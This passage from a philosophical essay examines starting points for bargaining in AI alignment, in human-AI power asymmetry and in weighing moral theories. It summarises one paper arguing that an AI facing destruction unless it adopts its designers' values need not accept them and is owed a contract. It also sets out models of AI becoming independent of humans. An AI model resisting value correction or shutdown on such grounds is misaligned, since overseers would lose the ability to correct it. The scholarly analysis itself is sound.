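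*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) argues that no system can follow "the values of humanity" in any useful detail, because the number of preferences people share falls rapidly as more people are included. It concludes that alignment, the attempt to make AI systems act on the right values, must be a process of negotiation. This is a persuasive reason to bargain, but it doesn't determine the starting point from which the principals should bargain.

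Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* that AI systems should approximate the agreements that the people affected would reach under ideal conditions. They score an arrangement with Nash's formula, measuring everyone's gains from a "non-cooperative baseline". Since finding the best arrangement can take a lot of computing, they let the system use a less demanding method, such as following a rule, when the expected benefit of simulating a negotiation doesn't justify the computing it requires.

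Levine and colleagues say that a contract should leave each person better off than their best outside option and must be free of deception, manipulation and coercion. But they don't explain how a system should work out the non-cooperative baseline, or whether past coercion may affect it. If the condition forbids only threats made during the bargaining, Ann and Bob could still start from (4, 1). If it also excludes what Ann gained by earlier sabotage, the designer needs something like the proviso.

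The experiment by Levine and colleagues avoids this problem because its cases begin with familiar rights. They gave language models 240 cases that an AI agent might face, such as whether to open a protected file when the colleague who owns it can't be reached. In the hard half of the cases, everyone involved would benefit if the agent broke a common rule. Models did poorly on these when told to reason from rules. Models that simulated a bargain nearly always chose the answer the researchers had marked as correct, but they produced the most text. Models that first decided which method to use came in between.

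In such cases, the owner starts with the right to keep others out and would waive it because she benefits. The experiment therefore in effect starts from existing entitlements, as Binmore does. Levine and colleagues don't offer this interpretation, and their results don't test it, since doing well doesn't require deciding whether the owner should have had the right in the first place.

*Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) uses the parties' outside options as the disagreement point, because each party would turn to them if the group failed to agree. Binmore would object that outside options should usually limit the agreement instead of serving as its baseline. The paper also finds that its conditions for rational choice under risk are inconsistent with any bargaining rule that treats the parties symmetrically in advance, including the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions. So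 a designer who insists on those conditions can't use Nash's rule to divide the surplus, even if Ann and Bob agree on a starting point.

*Fairness-Aware Performance Evaluation for Multi-Party Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) defines the disagreement point so generally that all three rows of the table fit.

*MoReBench* (2025), a benchmark for the moral reasoning of language models, includes Gauthier's starting point. In its description of his theory, the parties "negotiate from positions they attained without disadvantaging others". But the question it suggests for judging an action mentions only "their respective bargaining positions", so a model that relied on the question alone might accept positions gained by force. The benchmark describes several moral theories to test models on them, which is different from recommending that a shared system use Gauthier's.

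Another proposal makes the AI system itself a party to the contract. *Against Coercion* (2026) asks readers to imagine waking up as an intelligent machine whose designers will destroy it unless it adopts their values. Its author would not wholeheartedly accept the values under those conditions, and argues that alignment requires a mutually beneficial contract. The case is similar to Gauthier's story of the masters and slaves. But the absence test has the same problem here as with parents and children, because the machine would never have existed without its designers, so by that test destroying it may leave it no worse off. A non-coercive contract with an AI system would therefore need a different baseline.

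### When one party stops needing the other

All of these proposals assume that the parties have something to gain from one another. Mohseni (2026) examines what happens when that stops being true in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*. The paper models humanity and a population of AI systems, but Mohseni notes that if AI remains a tool, the stronger party is whoever controls it. The model therefore also applies to two organizations.

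Mohseni distinguishes the disagreement point from the no-interaction baseline, which is how each side would do without the other. For humans, this baseline is their situation before AI. Their disagreement point can be lower, so a peaceful and efficient agreement can leave them worse off than if they had never dealt with the AI. In the same way, Bob does worse at (8, 5) than at (3, 6).

In the model, humans and the AI divide one unit of resources. The AI produces at full capacity only if humans get enough to keep supplying labour, institutions and infrastructure. Otherwise it produces a fraction θ of what the same resources could yield. θ measures the AI's independence and is 0 if it can produce nothing without people and 1 if it doesn't need them. AI also makes the resources that humans hold more productive, so they can be as well off as before with less than the whole unit. The share they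 need for this is *h*.

Suppose first that the AI doesn't care about humans at all. Working alone with all the resources, it gets a fraction θ of its maximum output. If it leaves humans a share *x* and they cooperate, it gets 1 − *x*. It gains from cooperation only if *x* is less than 1 − θ, and humans do better than before AI only if *x* is more than *h*. Provided that *h* also covers what humans need to keep working, both can gain only if

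θ < 1 − h

If AI makes resources three times as productive in human hands, *h* is one third, and trade can keep both sides above their baselines only if θ is below two thirds. The AI's total capability doesn't appear in the condition because it increases what the AI gets alone and with human help in the same proportion.

Even when such a deal exists, humans may not get it. As the AI's bargaining power approaches its maximum, humans get only what keeps them working or what they would have if bargaining failed, whichever is better for them. Suppose they would keep half of what they had before AI if bargaining failed, and they need only a twentieth of the resources to keep working. They then end up with only that half, even if the AI can do nothing without them.

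Humans' second source of leverage is the damage they could do to the AI. If the AI is fully independent and indifferent to them, they can stay above their baseline only if they could destroy more than a fraction *h* of its maximum output. If that output grows while the damage they can do stays the same, the fraction they could destroy shrinks. Mohseni doesn't count such an arrangement as mutualism, because the AI would do better without humans.

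Once both kinds of leverage have gone, humans depend on the AI's alignment, which the model represents as the weight α that the AI gives to human payoffs relative to its own goal. Write κ for the AI's output per unit of resources. With full independence, the weight must be at least

κh / (κh + b)

where *b* is the human payoff before AI, about 0.63 on Mohseni's scale. If *h* is one third, the minimum weight is about 0.84 when κ is 10 and 0.998 when κ is 1,000. The numbers depend on the units for the two payoffs. The trend towards 1 also depends on the assumption that the AI's goals are insatiable, so that extra resources become ever more valuable to it relative to their value for humans.

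Mohseni tested this assumption by solving the model for 16,384 combinations of parameters. When the AI had high independence and bargaining power and humans would lose a lot in a conflict, the median weight required was 0.98 if the value of the AI's goal grew with its capability, and 0.51 if it didn't. So whether the AI needs moderate or nearly perfect alignment depends mostly on this assumption about its goals.

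Mohseni's model assumes, but doesn't show, that AI will become independent of humans. Mohseni allows that new kinds of human work might keep appearing, and concedes that humans would keep their baseline even after bargaining failed if an AI could get everything it wanted without taking anything people have. The result that depends least on these large conditions is that a bargain guarantees the weaker party only its payoff at the disagreement point.

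Suppose Ann's organization improves until it could earn 7 by itself, while a joint system would still produce 13. Bob could earn 6 by himself, so sharing a system adds nothing to what they could have by leaving each other alone. Suppose Ann has also become so much better at sabotage that a conflict would leave them with (11, 0.5). If they bargain from the conflict outcome, the surplus is 1.5 and they agree on (11.75, 1.25). Both still do better than they would in a conflict, but Bob gets far less than the 6 he could earn by himself.

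This is an inference from Mohseni's model, and it affects the three starting points differently. Buchanan's would move to (11.75, 1.25) because of Ann's new strength. Binmore's would keep Bob at 4 only while somebody enforced the contract. Mohseni makes a similar point about laws that protect humans from AI, which work only if whoever enforces them has both the power and the will to do so. Gauthier's proviso would still let Bob keep his 6 units, but Ann no longer hopes to gain from cooperating with Bob, which was Gauthier's reason for her to respect the proviso.

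Being useful as a group may not be enough either. Mohseni shows that if the AI can buy what it needs from any of several identical human groups, they undercut one another until each gets only its disagreement payoff. In one numerical example, an elite of 5 per cent of the population controls the computing that the AI depends on. The elite stays above its baseline without any alignment until the AI is 92 per cent independent. The rest of the population needs an alignment weight of 0.81 to stay above its own baseline when the AI is only half independent. The gap comes from assuming that ordinary people have less bargaining power and would lose more in a conflict, but both assumptions are plausible for people who take no part in Ann and Bob's negotiation.

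A party that expects to lose its leverage also has a reason to stop the project early. If Bob gets 5 from a joint system this year and expects 1.25 once Ann no longer needs him, he may block further development, even if it would increase the total. Ann could promise him a fixed share, but he has no reason to believe she will keep the promise when she is stronger. In Mohseni's model, humans halt AI development for the same reason. Mohseni recommends building devices that commit the AI to future terms while humans can still halt it.

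A shared system might serve as such a device. Critch has the parties choose the system's policy before it starts to act, so they could write Bob's future share into the policy while Ann still needs him. This would protect Bob only if Ann couldn't later retrain the system or replace it with her own, which she will want to do once she can earn more alone than she gets from her share of the joint system.

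### Whether to start from the proviso

The case for the proviso is better here than in many of the examples that caused trouble for Gauthier. Ann and Bob had their own staff, computers and customers before they began to talk, so accountants and engineers could roughly estimate how either organization would do if the other closed. Excluding the proceeds of sabotage also removes a reason to prepare for it, as Gauthier argued about raiding.

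The main objection is that Ann may refuse to join. Under the proviso she would get 5, which she already has under the present contract, so she would gain nothing by joining. If she were strong enough to get more than 5 from racing, she would lose by joining. Nobody can make her join, and if she stays out, there is no joint system to assess for fairness. This objection seems decisive against using the proviso alone when one party is much stronger. It is weaker when the parties are evenly matched, since both then lose heavily by racing.

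Ann and Bob might also disagree about the starting point and build separate systems that reflect their disagreement. If Ann's system insists on terms based on conflict and Bob's insists on terms based on the proviso, each demands 8 of the 13 units, and the two demands can't both be met. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) studied failures of this kind in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*. In one of their games, two players get (4, 1) if both choose one action, (2, 2) if both choose the other, and nothing if they choose differently. A system trained to maximize the total aims for the first outcome, and one trained to help the worse-off player aims for the second. When these two systems play each other, they get nothing, even though each follows a reasonable idea of fairness.

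Stastny and colleagues found that systems cooperated more when they could switch between norms. But a flexible system is easier to exploit. If Ann knows that Bob's system will also accept (8, 5), she has a reason to build one that accepts nothing less. So the separate systems that Ann and Bob would fall back on may do worse than (3, 6), even if nobody sabotages anything. Both therefore have a reason to settle the starting point before they build.

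A designer could combine the proviso with Binmore's starting point, though none of these authors proposes this. Ann and Bob would bargain from the contract in force and exclude anything that either gains by sabotage, or by preparing for it, after the talks begin. They would then agree on (7, 6), and each would gain 2 units. Ann would keep what she already has, and preparing for sabotage would not improve her terms. Bob would get 6 instead of the 8 he would get if they also excluded what Ann had gained by past pressure. The rule would also need an inspector who could detect and penalize sabotage during the talks, since Ann could otherwise gain by disrupting them.

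## An AI system that weighs several values or moral theories

Ann and Bob can each refuse to share a system, and what each would have after refusing affects the terms. A system with only one principal can face conflicts too. Ann might want her system to be both honest and kind, although some honest answers are unkind. She might also be unsure which moral theory is correct, which philosophers call moral uncertainty, and want the system to act sensibly anyway. Some philosophers propose treating the theories as parties to a bargain, but it is unclear where such a bargain would start.

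### Moral theories as bargainers

The most popular approach to moral uncertainty is to maximize expected choiceworthiness. An action's choiceworthiness according to a theory is the strength of the reasons for doing it if that theory is true. The agent multiplies each theory's score for an action by her credence in the theory (how probable she thinks it is), adds the results, and picks the action with the highest total. This works only if the theories' scores share a scale, and a theory she hardly believes can determine most of what she does. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, imagine a woman who is almost sure that insects feel nothing. Because about ten billion billion insects are alive at any time, she still devotes nearly all her time and money to relieving their suffering.

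In 2009 the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested imagining a parliament to which each theory sends delegates in proportion to the agent's credence in it. The delegates bargain and vote, and the agent does what they decide. Greaves, in *The Parliamentary Model of Moral Uncertainty*, notes that this leaves the bargaining procedure open, and fills the gap with a version of Nash's solution. Write *a* and *b* for an action's scores according to two theories, *p* and *q* for the scores at the disagreement point, and *w* for the credence in the first theory. The agent should choose the action that maximizes

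(a − p)^w × (b − q)^(1 − w)

With equal credences, this selects the same action as Nash's original formula. If the scores can be traded one for one, the first theory gets a share *w* of the surplus.

Like Nash's original, the rule doesn't depend on the units in which each theory measures value, so the theories need no common scale. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, add that this limits fanaticism, since a theory gains no influence just by assigning astronomical importance to everything. But the rule still needs a disagreement point. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt say that the talk of bargaining is "only metaphorical", and that there is no obvious fact about what would happen if theories failed to agree. They propose to pick whichever disagreement point makes the rule give good advice. This justifies the starting point by its outcomes, whereas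 for Gauthier a fair starting point was supposed to show that the outcome was fair.

### Candidates for the disagreement point

One candidate is the anti-utopia point, which gives each theory the lowest score it assigns to any available action. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt use the example of a man who distributes grants to show what can go wrong. He is unsure whether all sentient creatures matter or only humans do, and he scores four applications as follows.

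| Application | If all sentient creatures matter | If only humans matter |
|---|---|---|
| Cash for poor communities | 10 | 10 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
| Eradicating a disease | 15 | 9 |
| Migraine research on rats | −50 | 0 |

Suppose his credences are equal. Without the rat research, the anti-utopia point is (10, 0), and the rule selects disease eradication. With it, the point drops to (−50, 0), and the rule selects cash transfers, which are better for humans and worse for animals. Adding an option that harms rats therefore weakens the bargaining position of the theory on which rats matter, even though nobody was going to fund the research. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt propose taking the lowest scores only from Pareto-optimal actions, which exclude the rat research.

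Another candidate is the random dictator point, a lottery that gives each theory's favourite action a probability equal to the agent's credence in that theory. Greaves uses it in her slides. It is not clearly defined when a theory ranks several actions equally first, and it leads to strange advice when there are only two actions. Suppose someone is 90 per cent sure that eating meat is permissible and slightly better than abstaining, and 10 per cent sure that it is seriously wrong. No other option is better than the lottery according to both theories, so under the bargaining rule she should eat meat with 90 per cent probability, however serious the possible wrong. The anti-utopia point leads to the same lottery.

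The disagreement point could also be the result of doing nothing. This can bring back fanaticism, because a theory has a weak bargaining position if inaction would be terrible by its standard. Suppose an agent has 99 per cent credence in one theory and 1 per cent in another, and has these options:

| Option | Score on the 99 per cent theory | Score on the 1 per cent theory |
|---|---|---|
| First action | 1 | 0 |
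| Second action | 0 | 1 |
| Doing nothing | −1,000 | 0 |

The rule selects the second action. Both actions avoid the disaster, so either one secures nearly all of the possible gain according to the theory she believes.

Every candidate disagreement point also has a problem if some theory ranks all actions equally. No action then improves on the disagreement point by that theory's standard, so the product is always zero and the rule can't choose between actions. A designer could leave such theories out of the product.

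The advice also depends on how much the agent decides at once. In another example, a woman must decide whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give $1 million to homeless people or to reducing the risk of human extinction. She gives equal credence to a utilitarian theory, which makes the donation far more important, and common-sense morality, which makes the killing far more important. If she treats this as one decision, she lets the two die and funds work on extinction risk, which is close to the best outcome on both theories. If she takes the decisions separately, the rule requires a coin toss for each. An AI system that handled every request separately could therefore make many choices at random unnecessarily.

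Kaczmarek and colleagues argue that an agent should consider all the plans she is able to decide on now. This limits the options for people, who can't settle their whole lives in one decision, but an AI system that could plan much further ahead would have to bargain over many more.

In 2019 Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively judged bargaining inferior to at least one version of maximizing expected choiceworthiness. They are more neutral in the published version of *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2024). In a passage that Kaczmarek and colleagues quote, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt find bargaining neither obviously superior nor clearly inferior.

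### Whether a value can be coerced

None of these candidates is meant to exclude coercion, and there is probably none to exclude, since a value such as honesty cannot be imprisoned or lose property. If a system neglects honesty, the people it deceives are worse off, but no harm is done to honesty itself. Similarly, if a craving overpowers someone's better judgement, the only one who could be wronged is the person who has the craving.

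A designer could create something like coercion by running a separate program for each value and letting the programs obstruct one another in ways that affect the result. But the designer could also remove the programs' ability to obstruct one another, whereas a theorist cannot remove one person's ability to raid another.

Among cases without any such programs, the rat research case comes closest to a threat, because a harmful option that nobody would choose still weakens one theory's position. The disagreement point is poorly chosen, and a designer can fix that without deciding who has wronged whom.

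Coercion can still influence the weights through the people who set them. If a government forces a company to give privacy less weight in its system, the company and its users have a complaint. The designer would have to deal with that complaint as a conflict between people before asking how to balance privacy against other values.

### Ten hours for two values

Even if values could be coerced, Gauthier's absence test would not provide a starting point for them. The following example is inferred from his test, which Greaves and Cotton-Barratt don't include among their candidates. Suppose a system has 10 hours to divide between values X and Y, and each value's score is the number of hours the system spends on it. The system would spend all 10 hours on X if Y were absent, and all 10 on Y if X were absent. The absence test therefore gives (10, 10), which would take 20 hours, but only 10 are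 available.

No bargain can start from these disagreement scores, because every feasible division leaves at least one value below its score. The surplus is 10 − 20 = −10. Splitting this loss equally would give (5, 5), but that only divides a shortage, and neither side would gain by agreeing to it. Ann and Bob can both keep their undisturbed holdings of 3 and 6 bushels because each has their own labour and land, whereas X and Y depend on the same system.

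The result applies beyond the example. When every other value is removed, the remaining one controls the whole system, so the absence test gives each value the most it could ever get. This starting point is infeasible unless all the values can have that much at once, in which case they don't conflict and bargaining is unnecessary.

An exception arises when values make each other more productive. Suppose Y is honesty, and people would trust a dishonest system with only 4 hours of work and an honest system that lacked X with only 3. The absence test then gives (4, 3), and splitting the other 3 hours equally leads to (5.5, 4.5). This is closer to Ann and Bob's situation, because each value adds hours that the other can share.

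The proviso doesn't help in the original case either. If the system spends all 10 hours on X, X has no more than it would have without Y, and moving an hour to Y would leave X with less. The proviso makes an exception for avoiding a loss of one's own, so it permits this division and, by the same reasoning, any other. Torek found much the same for two farmers who both need the only good field.

The table sets the absence test beside other possible starting points, giving X and Y equal weight.

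| Starting point | X and Y before bargaining | X and Y after bargaining |
|---|---|---|
| Each value without the other | (10, 10) | No bargain possible |
| Equal shares in advance | (5, 5) | (5, 5) |
| System does nothing | (0, 0) | (5, 5) |
| System does nothing, at a cost of 4 to Y | (0, −4) | (7, 3) |
| Programs compete for the hours | (4.44, 1.11) | (6.67, 3.33) |
| Present habits | (7, 2) | (7.5, 2.5) |

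### Giving each value a share in advance

Kaczmarek and colleagues propose a theory that works like the second row. They imagine that each moral theory has a representative who owns a share of the agent's resources equal to the agent's credence in that theory. If the representatives make no deal, each spends her share as her theory recommends. They sign a contract only if they all prefer it to this outcome, and Nash's formula selects the contract.

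Lloyd, in *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, describes a banker with 60 per cent credence in a theory that favours global health and 40 per cent in one that favours future generations. Many people think she should split her donations 60–40, as the proposal recommends. Bargaining from the random dictator or anti-utopia point also gives that split if each theory's scores rise in proportion to the money its charities receive, but not in general. If the first theory's score rises only with the square root of what health charities receive, bargaining from the random dictator point gives them about half the money. If the theories' representatives receive their shares before bargaining, health charities still get 60 per cent, because neither representative has anything to offer the other.

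Sometimes the representatives can gain by trading. In an example from Kaczmarek and colleagues, Jane is equally unsure whether creating happy people is good or seriously wrong. One representative would spend half of Jane's savings on fertility treatment and the other would spend half on contraception, so their efforts would cancel out. Both theories see some value in malaria nets. In the example, spending everything on nets scores 3 on each theory, compared with 0 for the cancelled efforts, so the representatives agree to buy nets.

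When a choice leaves no resource to divide, Kaczmarek and colleagues give each representative a chance, by lottery, to make the whole decision. In their example, 10 giraffes and 20 canaries are trapped in two flooding mineshafts, and blocking one shaft saves the animals inside but drowns the others. Tossing a coin to choose between the shafts the two theories favour has an expected score of 15 on one theory and 7.5 on the other. Blocking neither shaft saves some animals in each and scores 16 and 8, so both representatives prefer it to the coin toss.

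If the representatives can't agree and the lottery decides, someone who is 90 per cent sure that it would be wrong to push a man in front of a trolley can still have a 10 per cent chance of doing it. The authors disagree about whether this is acceptable. As an alternative, they suggest taking whichever action the lottery makes most likely.

All of this depends on the theories having a right to their shares. Kaczmarek and colleagues model their approach on a market in which people already have well-defined property. Gauthier tried to explain why people have such rights before they bargain, and had trouble doing so even for people who grow their own grain. A theory's share comes from the agent's credence in it rather than from anything it has produced, so the justification must be that more probable theories should control more of what she does. That is reasonable, but it is already a principle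 about how to act under uncertainty, which the bargain was supposed to supply. For X and Y, this principle determines the whole outcome, since (5, 5) leaves nothing to bargain over.

The principle is also harder to apply to values than to theories. Ann's credences in two competing theories add up to one, but she may be certain that both honesty and kindness matter. Someone would then have to decide how much of the system's time each value deserves, which is most of the original problem.

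### Starting from inaction

If absence means that the whole system does nothing, the starting point is (0, 0), which is always feasible. Splitting the 10 hours equally then gives (5, 5), the same result as equal shares, but for a different reason. Here neither value is entitled to any hours, and the weights apply only to the gain from running the system.

The two approaches give different results when inaction isn't neutral. Suppose Y is the safety of a town's water supply, and an idle system lets the pipes decay, which is as bad for Y as losing 4 hours. The disagreement point becomes (0, −4). The surplus rises to 14 and each value gains 7, so the system spends 7 hours on X and only 3 on the water supply. The system therefore spends less time on the water supply when neglecting it would do more harm. A designer could avoid this by treating the present state of the pipes as Y's zero point,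 but that assumes Y is entitled to have somebody maintain them.

### Strength and habit

Buchanan's natural distribution has no obvious equivalent for values. The closest might be a system in which separate programs compete for the hours and use some of them up in competing. If Y's program has to spend twice as many hours as X's for the same effect, the contest that left Ann with 4 bushels and Bob with 1 would leave X with 4.44 hours and Y with 1.11. A bargain from there gives (6.67, 3.33). But the designer could have made Y's program the more efficient one, so the result depends on a programming choice, whereas Buchanan could say that nobody chose how strong Ann and Bob would be.

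Values can also work directly against each other, as Jane's theories do. Suppose a dollar spent on contraception prevented twice as many births as a dollar of fertility treatment created. Extending the scores of Kaczmarek and colleagues in this way moves the disagreement point from (0, 0) to (−5, 5). The representatives would then spend about 77 per cent of the money on nets and 23 per cent on contraception, for final scores of about −2.4 and 7.0. By the theory that favours births, Jane would have done better to keep her money. Equal shares therefore don't prevent the power to harm the other's projects from affecting the terms, because each representative remains free to spend its share against them.

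Binmore's status quo seems easier to find, because a designer can observe how the system behaves. Suppose the system has 10 hours and now spends 7 on X and 2 on Y, and wastes 1 switching between them. If a better schedule saves the wasted hour, the bargain divides it equally, so X gets 7.5 hours and Y gets 2.5. If the system already uses all 10 hours, no change can benefit both values, so the bargain leaves the current division in place.

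An AI system's existing habits may be the problem the designer wants to fix. If the people who rated its answers during training preferred flattery, the system may now give too little weight to honesty. If bargaining started from its present behaviour, honesty could gain only where flattery lost nothing. A new system has no habits, so its designer would first have to create some.

Binmore starts from the status quo because Ann won't give up her tribute for nothing. X can't refuse to give up hours, so Binmore's argument gives the designer no reason to compensate X if the designer moves 3 hours to Y. The designer may have other reasons for caution, such as customers who rely on the system's present behaviour. But then the customers are the ones who could lose, and the designer should consider their interests directly.

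### Terms that nobody negotiates

The starting point isn't always arbitrary when no actual negotiations take place. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, studies agents in distant parts of a very large universe who can't communicate or affect one another. Some of them may reason so similarly that one agent's decision to help with the others' goals is evidence that the others will do the same. Each may then expect to gain by pursuing a mixture of everyone's goals. But they have to work out the terms separately, and Treutlein suggests that the Nash bargaining solution might stand out to all of them.

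A Nash equilibrium is a natural disagreement point in this case. In Treutlein's main model, each agent at that point pursues its own goals in its own region. Treutlein compares this with another candidate, the threat point, in a two-player example. The table lists the first player's payoff first, and the descriptions of the actions are not Treutlein's.

| | Second helps | Second pursues own goal | Second harms the first |
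|---|---|---|---|
| First helps | 4, 4 | 2, 5 | −4, 2 |
| First pursues own goal | 5, 2 | 3, 3 | −3, 2 |

The Nash equilibrium is (3, 3), and a bargain from there gives each player 4. The threat point is (−3, 2), because the second player gives up 1 unit to lower the first player's payoff by 6. From that point, Nash's solution gives the players gains of 5.5 and 2.75, for final payoffs of 2.5 and 4.75. The first player therefore ends up with less than the 3 it would get if both ignored each other.

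Treutlein proves that the outcome under these terms can be a dependency equilibrium, meaning that the players can hold beliefs about how their choices are connected that make each player's action the best one for it. This kind of rationality therefore doesn't rule out terms based on threats. Treutlein offers other reasons to doubt them. People often can't commit to carrying out threats, and it seems reasonable for rational agents not to give in to coercion. Threats should matter even less when nobody makes any. He leaves the question open, though, because nobody bargains in his model either, and he still thinks bargaining theory is relevant to it.

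The Nash equilibrium has its own problem as a starting point when there are more than two agents. In one of Treutlein's examples, three agents get 5, 5 and 15 when each pursues its own goals. The first two could cooperate and get 8 each, leaving the third with 5, so they have no reason to accept less than 8 each. No feasible agreement gives them that much while keeping the third at 15. Treutlein suggests measuring each agent's gains from the best it could get if the others formed the coalitions that were worst for it, without making threats. In this example, that lowers the third agent's starting payoff from 15 to 5, removing the 10 units it had received only as a side effect of what the others were doing.

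Treutlein prefers bargaining to adding up everyone's goals on a common scale because adding them up can leave an agent worse off than it would be without a compromise, and that agent could then return to pursuing its own goals. This reason doesn't apply to X and Y, which can't withdraw from the system. Distance determines what each of Treutlein's agents controls, but within a single system the designer has to decide which hours X and Y each control before finding a Nash equilibrium. If each controls 5 and the programs that represent them spend those hours on their own values, the equilibrium is (5, 5), the same as giving them equal shares in advance.
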